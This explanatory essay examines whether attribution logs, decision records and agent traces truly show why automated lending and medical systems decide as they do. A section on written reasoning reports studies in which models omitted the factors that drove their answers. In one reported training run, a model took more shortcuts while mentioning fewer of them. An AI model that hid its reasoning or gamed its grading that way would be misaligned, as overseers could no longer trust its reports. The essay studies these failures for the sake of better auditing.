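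The objection to explanation methods concerns their use in single cases. A heat map may mark the kidney on a scan, but the doctor can't tell whether the software responded to the kidney's shape or to something else in that area, and so has to judge by intuition whether the explanation makes sense. The same methods may still help developers find patterns across many patients. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* finds that explanation methods in cancer imaging remain unstable and poorly validated.

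Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of software that supports clinical decisions, reports a similar argument that health professionals care more about using information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how the source produced it.

Internal validation tests a model on patients whom the developers held back from the training data. External validation, which is harder to pass, uses patients from elsewhere, such as other hospitals. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine rather than the disease. Rudin thinks a readable model would have made this obvious. Tests at hospitals with different machines could also have shown a fall in accuracy, but someone would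 still have had to find the cause.

### What a test can say about one patient

Suppose a hospital tests a referral model on 10,000 patients and finds that 95% of its recommendations are right. A 70-year-old patient wants to know how far to trust the recommendation in their own case. The hospital can look at more similar patients:

| Patients in the test | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 95% |
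| Aged 60 or over | 2,000 | 87% |
| Aged 60 or over, with the same two other illnesses | 12 | 83% |

The last group is the most relevant but also the smallest. With 10 correct recommendations out of 12, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%. More testing would narrow the interval, but no group matches the patient exactly. Even a very accurate estimate of the rate would not show whether this recommendation is wrong.

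Lenders learn whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether the people they refused would have. They therefore cannot use tests on past loans to measure how many refusals were wrong, unless they sometimes lend to people they would normally refuse.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that there is no need to choose between testing and explaining. They want thorough testing by default and would decide for each use whether people also need explanations. They note that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often study unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins.

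Cinà and colleagues also think the heat-map problem mostly concerns images. In a health record, "glucose" and "body mass index" have clear meanings. If the software gives a worrying laboratory result no weight, a doctor can notice and distrust the prediction for that patient. This reply is fairly convincing for lending, where most features come from a table. However, they concede that explanations can be unfaithful to the model and that people can deliberately fool SHAP. They too would use a simple model whenever possible.

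The argument for relying on tested results instead of explanations is weakest for refusal letters. Doctors and patients mainly want the right treatment, and good average results are strong evidence that the software helps. A refused applicant also wants to know what to dispute. If a stranger's late payment was wrongly recorded in the applicant's file, a letter citing "late payment in the past year" would lead them to the error, but a letter saying the model is right 95% of the time would not.

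### What would remain of the three measures

A lender that followed Rudin could do without a separate attribution log, since the stored features and the formula already give the points for each term. It would still need decision records, because staff can find a typing error only by comparing the entry with the original document. Halts would also remain useful, because a readable formula can face cases very different from anything in its training data, as the newcomer's loan shows. Rudin warns that a medical model may have the same problem.

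A hospital that followed Ghassemi and colleagues would not use attributions to justify individual decisions, though its developers might still study them across many patients. It would need records linking each recommendation to the patient's outcome to check whether the model was still as accurate as in the original tests. It would also have a particularly strong reason to halt the system when a patient was unlike those in the tests, because the test results would be its only grounds for trusting the model.

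## Do attribution logs report what the model did?

The attribution log for the refused applicant gives 25 points to high utilisation, 15 to the late payment and 5 to the short file. Those numbers compare the applicant with someone who has none of the three features and scores 10. The lender could just as well have compared them with an approved applicant who has high utilisation but no late payment and no short file. That person scores 30, which leaves 25 points to explain. Utilisation gets none of them, because both people have it. The late payment gets 15, and the short file gets 10, because a short file always adds 10 points when utilisation is high.

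The leading reason is now the late payment, followed by the short file, which the original letter left out. The model and the applicant are the same as before. Neither calculation contains a mistake, since each set of numbers adds up exactly to the difference it explains, which is between 55 and 10 in the first calculation and between 55 and 30 in the second.

There are six kinds of approved applicant in the example, and any of them could serve as the baseline:

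| Features of the baseline applicant | Score | Utilisation | Late payment | Short file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Short file | 10 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Late payment | 25 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Late payment, short file | 25 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 30 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| High utilisation, short file | 40 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Utilisation ranks first in four rows and the late payment in two. Averaging the rows gives 18.3, 10 and 3.3, but someone still has to choose how to weight them. If most approved applicants had high utilisation, an average weighted by their numbers would put the late payment first.

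Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit files to measure how often the leading reason for a refusal changes with the comparison group. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 random applicants who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 who had narrowly passed and whom the model treated most similarly. The leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants, compared with 7% when they replaced the trained model with the true formula.

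The most extreme case is an applicant with a serious recent late payment who had used 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The random group had also used 53% on average, so revolving credit contributed almost nothing (−0.07 log odds) when the applicant was compared with that group, while late payments contributed 1.87. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they had used only 27% of their limits. Compared with that group, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61.

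### Eight tests of faithfulness

If several answers can be arithmetically correct, a lender needs some other way to judge which is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed. Researchers have proposed many tests. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* analyses eight of them and sorts them into three groups:

| Group | Test | An explanation does well if |
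|---|---|---|
| The numbers match the model's responses | Explanation infidelity | its numbers predict how far the score moves when inputs change |
| | Faithfulness correlation | features with larger totals cause larger changes when replaced |
| The named features matter | Comprehensiveness | removing them lowers the score a lot |
| | AOPC | removing features from the top of the ranking lowers the score quickly |
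| | PGI | disturbing the top features changes the prediction a lot |
| The named features are enough | Sufficiency | keeping only them keeps the score high |
| | Insertion AUC | restoring features from the top brings the score back quickly |
| | PGU | disturbing all the other features changes little |

Each test requires choosing which altered inputs to try, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. The paper shows that any two of the measures infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

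One of its credit examples shows the conflict. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Feature | Fall if only this feature is corrected | Rise if only this feature is present | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 4 | 0 | 2 |
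| High utilisation | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the lender may name only one reason, comprehensiveness and sufficiency favour different ones, though both results are true of the model. Comprehensiveness favours utilisation or the short history, because removing either lowers the log odds the most. Sufficiency favours late payments, because neither of the other two would have any effect by itself.

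Even a single test can rank two explanations differently depending on which features it removes. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change an explanation predicts and the change that occurs. In the loan example, the Shapley values predict that removing high utilisation would lower the score by 25, but the true fall is 30. An explanation that gave 30, 15 and 10 points would be exactly right whenever the test removed one feature, so it does better than the Shapley values if the test only removes features one at a time. But it would predict a fall of 40 if the test removed utilisation and the short file together, and the true fall is 30. If the test makes all seven possible removals equally often, the Shapley values have the lower average squared error, 14 against 29.

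The paper concludes that these disagreements are not measurement errors, so finding the best metric won't settle them. An explanation can only be accurate about a definite claim, and a list of features alone doesn't specify one. It could mean that the decision depended on these features, or that these features were enough to produce it. The lender has to decide which claim it is making and justify that choice based on the explanation's form, its purpose and the disclosure rules.

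For credit letters, the paper applies this to Nair and colleagues' procedure from Wells Fargo and takes a firm view only on the choice of baseline, which should be an approved applicant close to the approval line. This is because a letter explains why the lender refused the application and should show the applicant where it fell short. The procedure allows such a baseline, but Nair and colleagues' illustration used a much stronger applicant.

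The paper leaves open how to treat interactions. In the example above, a letter with two reasons based on Shapley values would name late payments and inquiries, although correcting utilisation or the short history would help more than correcting either. If the bureau had misreported the utilisation, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking features by what each correction would achieve fails when a penalty applies if either of two problems is present. Fixing one problem leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either.

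In the loan example, following the advice on baselines would also leave utilisation out of the letter, even though paying down the cards would be enough to get the loan. This is because the approved applicant closest to the line differs from the refused one only in the late payment.

### Retraining the same model 100 times

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and training usually involves some randomness. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, tested how much this randomness affects attributions. They used data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts from 2005, 22% of which defaulted, and trained 100 XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked the 79 features by the sum of their absolute SHAP values over all the accounts.

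They measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

where m is the number of rankings, n is the number of features, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's total rank and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here it was 0.9775.

This apparent near-perfect agreement comes mostly from the two ends of the list. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models, and a two-month payment delay in September ranked second in 93. A feature marking an eight-month delay in April ranked last in all 100, as expected, since only two of the 30,000 accounts had one. The middle of the list was much less stable. A feature showing that the customer carried a balance in August, which was true of about half the accounts, had 25 different ranks across the models, from 15th to 61st.

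The rankings changed for some features that might appear in a refusal letter. The amount paid in August ranked anywhere from fourth to ninth. Lin and Wang advise lenders to look closely at such features before using them to explain refusals. However, their rankings cover all accounts together, so the study doesn't show how often one applicant's reasons would change. It also used only one dataset and one type of model.

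This instability is a problem because two identical applicants could receive different reasons if one applied before the lender retrained its model and the other applied afterwards. This could happen even if each log accurately described its own model.

### Can an attribution predict the effect of a change?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions do not, in general, show whether changing a feature would improve the outcome. But applicants will probably read a letter as advice, and assume that if utilisation counted against them, reducing it should help.

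Two imaginary models that use only card utilisation show why:

| Utilisation | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (baseline) | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 35 | 50 |
| 60% (applicant) | 40 | 40 |
| 70% | 45 | 30 |

Both models score the applicant ten points above the baseline, so utilisation gets +10 in both. Paying the cards down to 50% would lower the score by 5 under model A but raise it by 10 under model B, so nobody can predict the effect from the +10 alone.

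The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline, which is essentially SHAP's local accuracy property. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

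There are also two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the case, and that the baseline includes some values outside the small range the user is asking about. The second, which ordinary neural networks meet, is that the family of models can combine any behaviour near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose the user wants to know whether the score rises or falls with utilisation near the applicant. Let specificity be the probability of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the probability of recognising a falling one, each for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

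specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss is right half the time in both cases, so it already reaches this limit. The proof shows that, for any attribution and any behaviour near the case, some model in the family has both.

This is a worst-case result. It does not apply to linear models, or to the loan formula's yes/no features, which have no values "near" the applicant's. A lender can also rule out model B by forcing its model's score to rise with utilisation, but the lender then knows the direction without attributions.

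Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether real models avoid the worst case. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

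They suggest changing the feature and rerunning the model as often as necessary. A lender can do this easily because it has the model, but an applicant who has only the letter cannot. Any advice on what to change should therefore come from such reruns, not from the attribution log.

### Features that could not have changed the outcome

The short file gets 5 or 10 points in several rows of the baseline table, although it made no difference to the refusal. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) treats such results as proof that Shapley values are the wrong tool for explaining decisions.

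Their argument depends on defining a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of features that guarantee the outcome, whatever values the other features have. The refused applicant has only one such set, high utilisation plus the late payment, so the short file is irrelevant. Yet with the baseline that scores 30, the short file gets 10 points and utilisation gets none.

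Some of this conflict arises because the log explains the score, while the definition concerns the refusal. If the lender attributed the refusal instead, counting it as 1 and a loan as 0, the original baseline would give utilisation and the late payment one half each and the short file zero. But Marques-Silva and Huang show that this repair does not always work. They give the example of a small decision tree with four yes/no inputs that returns 0 when all four are 0. Because the last three being 0 guarantees that result, the first input is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, while the other three get −0.12 each, so the only irrelevant input has the largest value.

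They then checked all 65,534 functions of four yes/no inputs, excluding the two that always return the same answer. In 62% of them, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one case. Each function has 16 cases, so that figure overstates how often a single explanation would go wrong. Counted by case, their results give a rate of about 10%. An irrelevant input outranked all the others in only 0.16% of cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones with any number of variables, but it doesn't show how often this happens in models that lenders use.

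Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. Switching the first input in the tree would change the result if the fourth input were 1. Shapley values average over such possibilities, so they give the first input some credit. That is reasonable for someone studying how the model uses its inputs, but it could mislead an applicant who wants to know what produced this refusal. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses "misleading" specifically to mean that SHAP scores break the relevance rule.

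The group no longer rejects Shapley values altogether. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws solely to v(S), the value that the calculation gives to each set of features. The paper proposes setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the outcome and to 0 otherwise, which needs no baseline. For the refused applicant, this gives one half each to utilisation and the late payment, and zero to the short file.

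That answer would suit a refusal letter, but it takes a lot of computation. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, which means that no known method is fast in every case. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues therefore check the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so it may not hold for an applicant outside that sample.

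Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features under both methods on 11 datasets. On their scale, 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no overlap. The averages ranged from 0.84 on a small iris dataset to roughly 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which seems too strong given the 0.84. The comparison also can't show which ranking would be more useful to an applicant.

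### Explanations chosen to mislead

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could fool the attribution methods LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial records, many of which don't resemble any real person's. They built a classifier that detected the unrealistic records and ignored race when answering them, but decided real cases by race, so the explanations named innocent features. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagreed about the same prediction, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

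Later research found that the eight faithfulness tests also disagree with one another, so they don't settle the disagreements between methods. A lender can also hide a factor without a trick model, through its choice of baseline. Suppose its formula added 20 points for living in a certain district. If the lender always compared refused applicants with approved people from the same district, the district would get zero points in every log entry. Each entry would be correct, but no letter would mention the district. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* cites earlier warnings that this sort of ambiguity lets companies choose explanations that are hard to contest.

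The simplest reply from supporters of attribution logs is to fix the baseline in advance and record it, as Kroll and colleagues recommend for decision policies in general. This stops a lender from choosing a convenient comparison for each applicant, but it would not expose the district rule, because the lender could fix "an approved person from the same district" as the baseline. To find the rule, an auditor would have to recompute the attributions with a different baseline.

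Sudjianto and Burakov replace correlated features as a group, which makes the artificial records more realistic and so harder for a trick model to recognise. But they do not check whether combinations across groups are plausible, so some unrealistic records remain.

A lender could also report how uncertain each reason is. In the loan example, the log could record that utilisation is the leading reason under four of the six possible baselines. For a real applicant, it could record how often the leading reason stays the same when the comparison group changes or the model is retrained. A reason that holds in 48 of 50 comparisons deserves more confidence than one that holds in 27.

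Finally, developers can test attributions on a model whose formula they know. Sudjianto and Burakov did this in a simulation, deliberately writing the formula so that, at high utilisation, a younger file meant less risk. The applicant with the $30,809 limit had a credit history of more than 24 years, and file age counted against them by 0.40 log odds in the attribution. The exact figure from the formula was 0.46, so the attribution was nearly right, though a loan officer would probably take it for a bug. With a real model, staff would not have known whether the odd result came from the model or the explanation.

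### Which defects matter for which use

The choice of baseline matters least for finding faults. Staff who watch for sudden changes need to use the same baseline every day, but many baselines would reveal that every file had suddenly become empty. Retraining causes more trouble. If a different random seed can move a feature from 15th to 61st place, a jump after an update may mean nothing, so staff should compare attributions within one model version. The impossibility theorem matters when developers want to confirm that a model ignores something, such as a mark on an X-ray. An attribution of zero doesn't prove this, so they should alter the mark and run the model again.

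For reason codes, the baseline matters most, because it can change which reasons the applicant sees. Irrelevant features matter too, because listing them directs the applicant to changes that would not have helped. The lender can manage both problems by using baselines near the approval line and rerunning the model to check that correcting each listed factor, alone or with others on the list, could have led to a loan. It should run the same check on the factors it leaves out.

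Attributions are weakest as proof of fairness. The lender has a motive to choose a baseline that makes the model look fair, and any feature with the same value in the baseline and the applicant's file gets an attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. Even if race correctly gets zero, the model could still discriminate through features correlated with race. An auditor would learn more by running the stored model on real applications, changing the suspect feature, and comparing refusal rates between groups.

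## Does a full record show what caused the decision, and what does keeping it cost?

With the loan formula, anyone who has the decision record can change one input, recalculate and see whether the refusal stands. Suppose the lender replaces the formula with an agent. It reads the application, retrieves the bureau report, searches the lender's guidelines, calls a fraud-checking tool and enters a recommendation. A log of these steps shows what the agent did, but it may not show which step led to the refusal.

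This is difficult partly because an agent may take dozens of steps. A language model also usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, so a second run on the same application may go differently. The fraud-checking tool may give a different answer next week, when it has new data. Later steps also depend on earlier ones. If the agent had found a different guideline, it might have asked the fraud tool a different question, and the log would not contain the answer.

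### Re-running one step

Ajay Mahale studies this problem in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* using an artificial chain of four steps, simple enough to work out by hand. In terms of a loan, the steps could be:

1. Greeting: the agent picks one of two greetings for the letter by a coin toss. Nothing else depends on it.
2. Guideline: the agent retrieves a lenient guideline (1) or a strict one (0), also by a coin toss.
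3. Layout: the agent picks one of two page layouts by a coin toss. Nothing else depends on this either.
4. Entry: the agent enters a lenient recommendation (1) or a strict one (0). The entry matches the guideline 90% of the time and is the opposite otherwise.

The outcome is 0.5 × guideline + 0.5 × entry. In the run under investigation, both the guideline and the entry were lenient, so the outcome was 1.

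To measure a step's effect, an investigator has the agent redo that step many times, averages the new outcomes and subtracts the actual outcome. The result depends on how the investigator treats the later steps.

One option is to redraw the random choices in the later steps. If the agent redoes the greeting, it also draws a new guideline and a new entry. Each is lenient half the time, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Redoing the guideline gives the same figure, so this method can't distinguish the greeting, which had no influence, from the guideline, which had the most. Mahale proves that this happens in every run of the chain, so more re-runs would not help.

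The other option is to reuse the original randomness. Software makes a random choice by drawing a number, and a later step that gets the same number in the same situation makes the same choice. With the numbers reused, redoing the greeting changes nothing. Redoing the guideline makes it strict half the time, and the entry changes with it, so the average outcome is again 0.5.

| Step redone | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with original randomness |
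|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 |
| Guideline | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Layout | −0.05 | 0 |
| Entry | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The second method gives the right answer here, but it fails in about one run in ten, when the entry is the opposite of the guideline. With the original randomness, the entry stays the opposite whatever the guideline is. One is always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is always 0.5 and the method gives the guideline an effect of exactly zero. In a simulation of 300 runs, the entry was the opposite of the guideline in 18, and the method gave the guideline zero effect in all 18.

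The guideline still had an influence in those runs. If the investigator holds the entry at strict and redoes only the guideline, the average outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The two influences cancel exactly only because the guideline and the entry have equal weight. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the guideline's effect in such a run would be +0.1, which is small and has the opposite sign from its usual effect. Misleadingly small numbers could be common in real systems even if exact zeros are rare.

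A zero can also mean that the test could not have found an effect. If the entry always matched the guideline, redoing it would never change it, and the investigator would record no effect, however important the entry was. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often each step changed when the agent redid it.

Dividing the guideline's effect into a direct part and a part that works through later steps creates another problem, because the two parts can have opposite signs. A retrieved document might support a loan directly but also prompt a later check to raise a flag. In one of Mahale's examples, the direct effect is −0.10 and the effect through the later step is +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the later step's share of it is 133%. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share before discovering that statisticians had warned against it decades earlier.

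There is also more than one sensible way to define the cause. An earlier method by Jaineet Shah finds the last step with a detectable effect, which is roughly where the outcome became fixed. Mahale ran both methods on 60 runs of the chain. Shah's method picked out the entry every time, while the guideline had the largest effect with original randomness in 52 runs. Neither answer is wrong, but a lender that reports "the step that caused the refusal" has to specify which definition it used.

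### What the record would have to hold

From these methods, Mahale derives twelve requirements for an agent's records. These are the ones that matter most for re-running a step:

| What to record | Why | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the steps and whose output each one used | To know what came before the step | Small |
| Each step's inputs and outputs | To have something to replace | Grows with the number of steps |
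| A key that regenerates each random draw | To reuse the original randomness | None if built in from the start, but impossible to add later |
| The probability of each word the model could have chosen | To keep the two runs as similar as possible | The highest |
| Versions of the model, software and processor | To tell a change in the agent from a change in the computer | Small |
| Whether each tool is safe to run again | To avoid sending a second letter or payment | Small |
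| The outside data each tool read, and when | To give the tool the same data again | Grows with the number of steps |

Mahale thinks most monitoring software already records enough to put the steps in order. EU law will require logs for high-risk systems, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the law does not specify a log of an agent's session.

The word probabilities matter because reusing a random number doesn't guarantee the same word choice if the preceding text has changed. Suppose the model first gave three words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and gives them 40%, 30% and 30% after the change. A draw of 0.45 would pick the first word before the change and the second word after it. The two runs agree on 80% of possible draws. A better matching method, which needs both sets of probabilities, reaches 90%. The gap can be much larger with a realistic vocabulary. In one of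 Mahale's simulations with 100,000 words, the better method agreed 82% of the time and simple reuse less than 1%.

Even identical text and settings may not reproduce a run. In 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, with the randomness in its word choice turned off, and got 80 different answers. The answers all matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) before diverging. They diverged because the server groups requests differently depending on how busy it is, which slightly changes the arithmetic. With software that removes this dependence, all 1,000 answers were identical. A lender that rents its model from another company may not be able to insist on such software.

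None of this has been tested on real decisions. Mahale planned an experiment to check whether the steps that stand out in ordinary logs, such as those that took longest or produced the most text, determine the outcome, and predicted that they often do not. Mahale published the plan without results because the experiment needed a live regulated system and none was available.

A refused applicant may not need this much. The lender could run the agent 100 times on the stored application with the stranger's late payment in it and 100 times without. If the agent refused 90 times in the first group and 15 in the second, the late payment clearly matters. This avoids the confusion over the greeting because it compares two averages, rather than an average and a single outcome. In Mahale's chain, the average outcome is 0.5 with either greeting, but 0.95 with the lenient guideline and 0.05 with the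 strict one. The lender would need the inputs, the versions and a way to answer any new queries the agent sent to its tools, but no random keys. It would learn how the late payment usually affects the agent's decisions, but not whether the payment changed the outcome of the applicant's own run.

### Versions, approvals and the people involved

Many disputes about a language model concern who changed what, and when. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the fictional example of a bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its guidance and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings were in use, and who had approved them.

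Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail combines automatic entries, such as when a training run ends or a setting changes, with entries that people write. A manager who approves a new version or waives a safety check must record the reason for the decision and its scope. Each entry identifies the model, dataset and deployment, so an investigator can list every event recorded for the mortgage chatbot in the month before the complaint. They also wrote a small software library that records such events in a hash-chained log.

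Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their trail provides a verifiable sequence of events, "not causal explanation." It would show that someone changed the chatbot's instructions two days before the conversation, but the bank would still have to test whether the change caused the bad advice.

A log of the software's actions can also miss failures in how people worked with it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes recording when authority passed between a person and the system, the system's intended and actual roles, when a person checked its work, how they corrected misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates this with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about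 bereavement fares.

In the lender's case, the log might show that an officer opened the file at 14:01 and the refusal went out at 14:03. It would not show whether the officer had the authority to stop the refusal or thought the agent had already decided. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a log which does not record how events relate to one another may satisfy a duty to keep logs but cannot show that effective human oversight was possible.

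### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A lender could store this text with each decision, and it would be much easier to read than a table of attributions. If the agent wrote "the applicant paid late in January", the applicant would know what to dispute.

But the text may leave out what influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions too, but their written reasoning gave other justifications.

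Training can make such omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good grade without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

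This was one small run and not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. A lender could make the same mistake by penalising its agent for mentioning an applicant's neighbourhood, since the agent might stop mentioning it but keep using it.

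Software that checks whether written reasoning is faithful is not yet reliable enough to solve this. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested six types of detector on 14,996 pieces of reasoning from eight families of models. Every existing detector lost at least 0.15 in AUC under new conditions, such as another subject, model or language. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when the language changed, slightly worse than guessing. More than 80% of the instability in the verdicts came from changing the random seed. Their own detector was more stable, but it gave no verdict in 51% of cases, and averaging four runs of an existing detector worked almost as well.

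Mohammad and colleagues also prove a limit on detectors that only observe how a model responds to changes. If a model that uses its written reasoning and one that merely produces it respond identically to all of these changes, no such detector can tell them apart.

The written reasoning is still worth storing because it can contain useful leads. If the agent wrote that the applicant earned $2,000 a month and the payslip shows $5,000, staff can check both figures and run the agent again with the correct figure. The text is much weaker evidence that a factor had no influence.

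### Storage and speed

For an ordinary decision system, storage is cheap. Suppose a lender makes a million decisions a day and stores 5 kilobytes for each, the top of Solozobov's range for a sampled entry. That comes to 5 gigabytes a day, or about 0.9 terabytes in six months. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing it would cost about $18 a month. The other rows below use the upper end of his estimates for lightweight and full entries, followed by two illustrative agents:

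| Stored for each decision | Size | Per day | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight entry | 0.5 kB | 0.5 GB | 0.09 TB |
| Sampled entry | 5 kB | 5 GB | 0.9 TB |
| Full entry | 20 kB | 20 GB | 3.6 TB |
| Agent with 30 steps of 20 kB | 600 kB | 600 GB | 109 TB |
| Agent, all probabilities for 2,000 words | 400 MB | 400 TB | 73,000 TB |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 words and two bytes per probability. Few organisations would store that much for every decision. They could store probabilities for only the most likely words, or accept the less precise comparison that Mahale describes for records without probabilities. A hospital that stored a 10-megabyte scan with each decision would need 2,000 times as much space per decision as the lender, whose entries are 5 kilobytes each.

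Speed matters more than space for some systems. Solozobov collected published benchmarks for five ways of making a log tamper-evident and estimated how many of his own, larger entries each could handle per second:

| Method | Published benchmark | Lightweight entries (estimate) | Full entries (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, one worker process | 130 | 25–65 | 3–13 |
| Blockchain shared by approved organisations | 3,000–3,500 | 1,000–2,000 | 100–300 |
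| Merkle tree | 12,000 | 3,000–6,000 | 300–1,000 |
| Hash tree organised by time | 700,000 | 150,000–350,000 | 15,000–70,000 |
| Trusted hardware | Over 1,000,000 | 200,000–500,000 | 20,000–100,000 |

The estimates assume that lightweight entries reduce speed by a factor of 2 to 5 and full entries by a factor of 10 to 50, but Solozobov measured neither factor. The hash-chain figures are probably too low, because that benchmark already used fairly large entries and included the time the software took to authorise each action.

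A million decisions a day is an average of about 12 per second, so a few worker processes could handle the lender's records even with the slower methods. A card network or trading firm that makes thousands of decisions per second has fewer options. Trusted hardware slowed demanding programs by 2% to 7% in the published tests, but the processors had only 128 megabytes of protected memory. Their built-in counters, which help detect deleted entries, wore out after about a million uses, so a lender that advanced the counter once per decision would wear it out in a day.

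An organisation can avoid slowing its decisions by completing the record afterwards. Solozobov points out that the logging software may then fail or fall behind, leaving gaps in the evidence.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Complete records conflict with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect and keep no more personal data than it needs. They also make it harder to delete a person's data on request. A hash chain makes deletion harder still, because removing one entry breaks the link to the next.

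Solozobov suggests storing hashes in place of personal data, and also making the data unreadable by revoking the encryption key. If the lender uses a separate key for each applicant, it can destroy one key and leave the chain intact. But the lender can then no longer rebuild that applicant's decision, so an applicant who plans to dispute a refusal should wait before asking for deletion.

Hashing alone gives little privacy to values with few possibilities, such as birth dates. A century has only about 36,500 dates, and a computer can hash all of them in a fraction of a second and look for a match. To prevent this, the lender has to combine such values with a secret random number before hashing them.

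Longer retention increases these risks. Mahale wants organisations to keep an agent's records for as long as its technical documentation, which in EU law means ten years instead of a minimum of six months. At 5 kilobytes per decision, the lender would then hold about 18 terabytes of its applicants' financial histories. The storage would still be affordable, but a thief could steal ten years of data at once.

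Staff have privacy interests too. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing language-model applications. The company's developers could then see each model call and diagnose errors that customers reported, but the log identified only the customer organisation, not the person who had checked a result. Adding names would have required changes to the login and logging systems and might have conflicted with data privacy.

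Suppliers may refuse to share their logs because they contain trade secrets. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a supplier instead publish a signed pointer that gives a log entry's location and number and a few details that aren't sensitive, such as the model version and a hash of the model file. An auditor could then confirm that the lender used the version the supplier had tested, without seeing the training data or test results. The pointer would not help the auditor judge the quality of the tests.

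If the model's supplier, the fraud-checking company and the lender each keep part of an agent's log, somebody also has to be able to combine the parts. Mahale would require all three to use a common identifier and document who holds which part. The lender would have to negotiate these terms, and access to the random keys, before the agent made its first decision.

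## Can a system tell that it is outside its limits?

A lender can set a sensible limit, such as "only people with some borrowing history", but its system still has to detect cases outside that limit. When nobody can write the limit as a simple rule, the system relies on distance, density or confidence checks.

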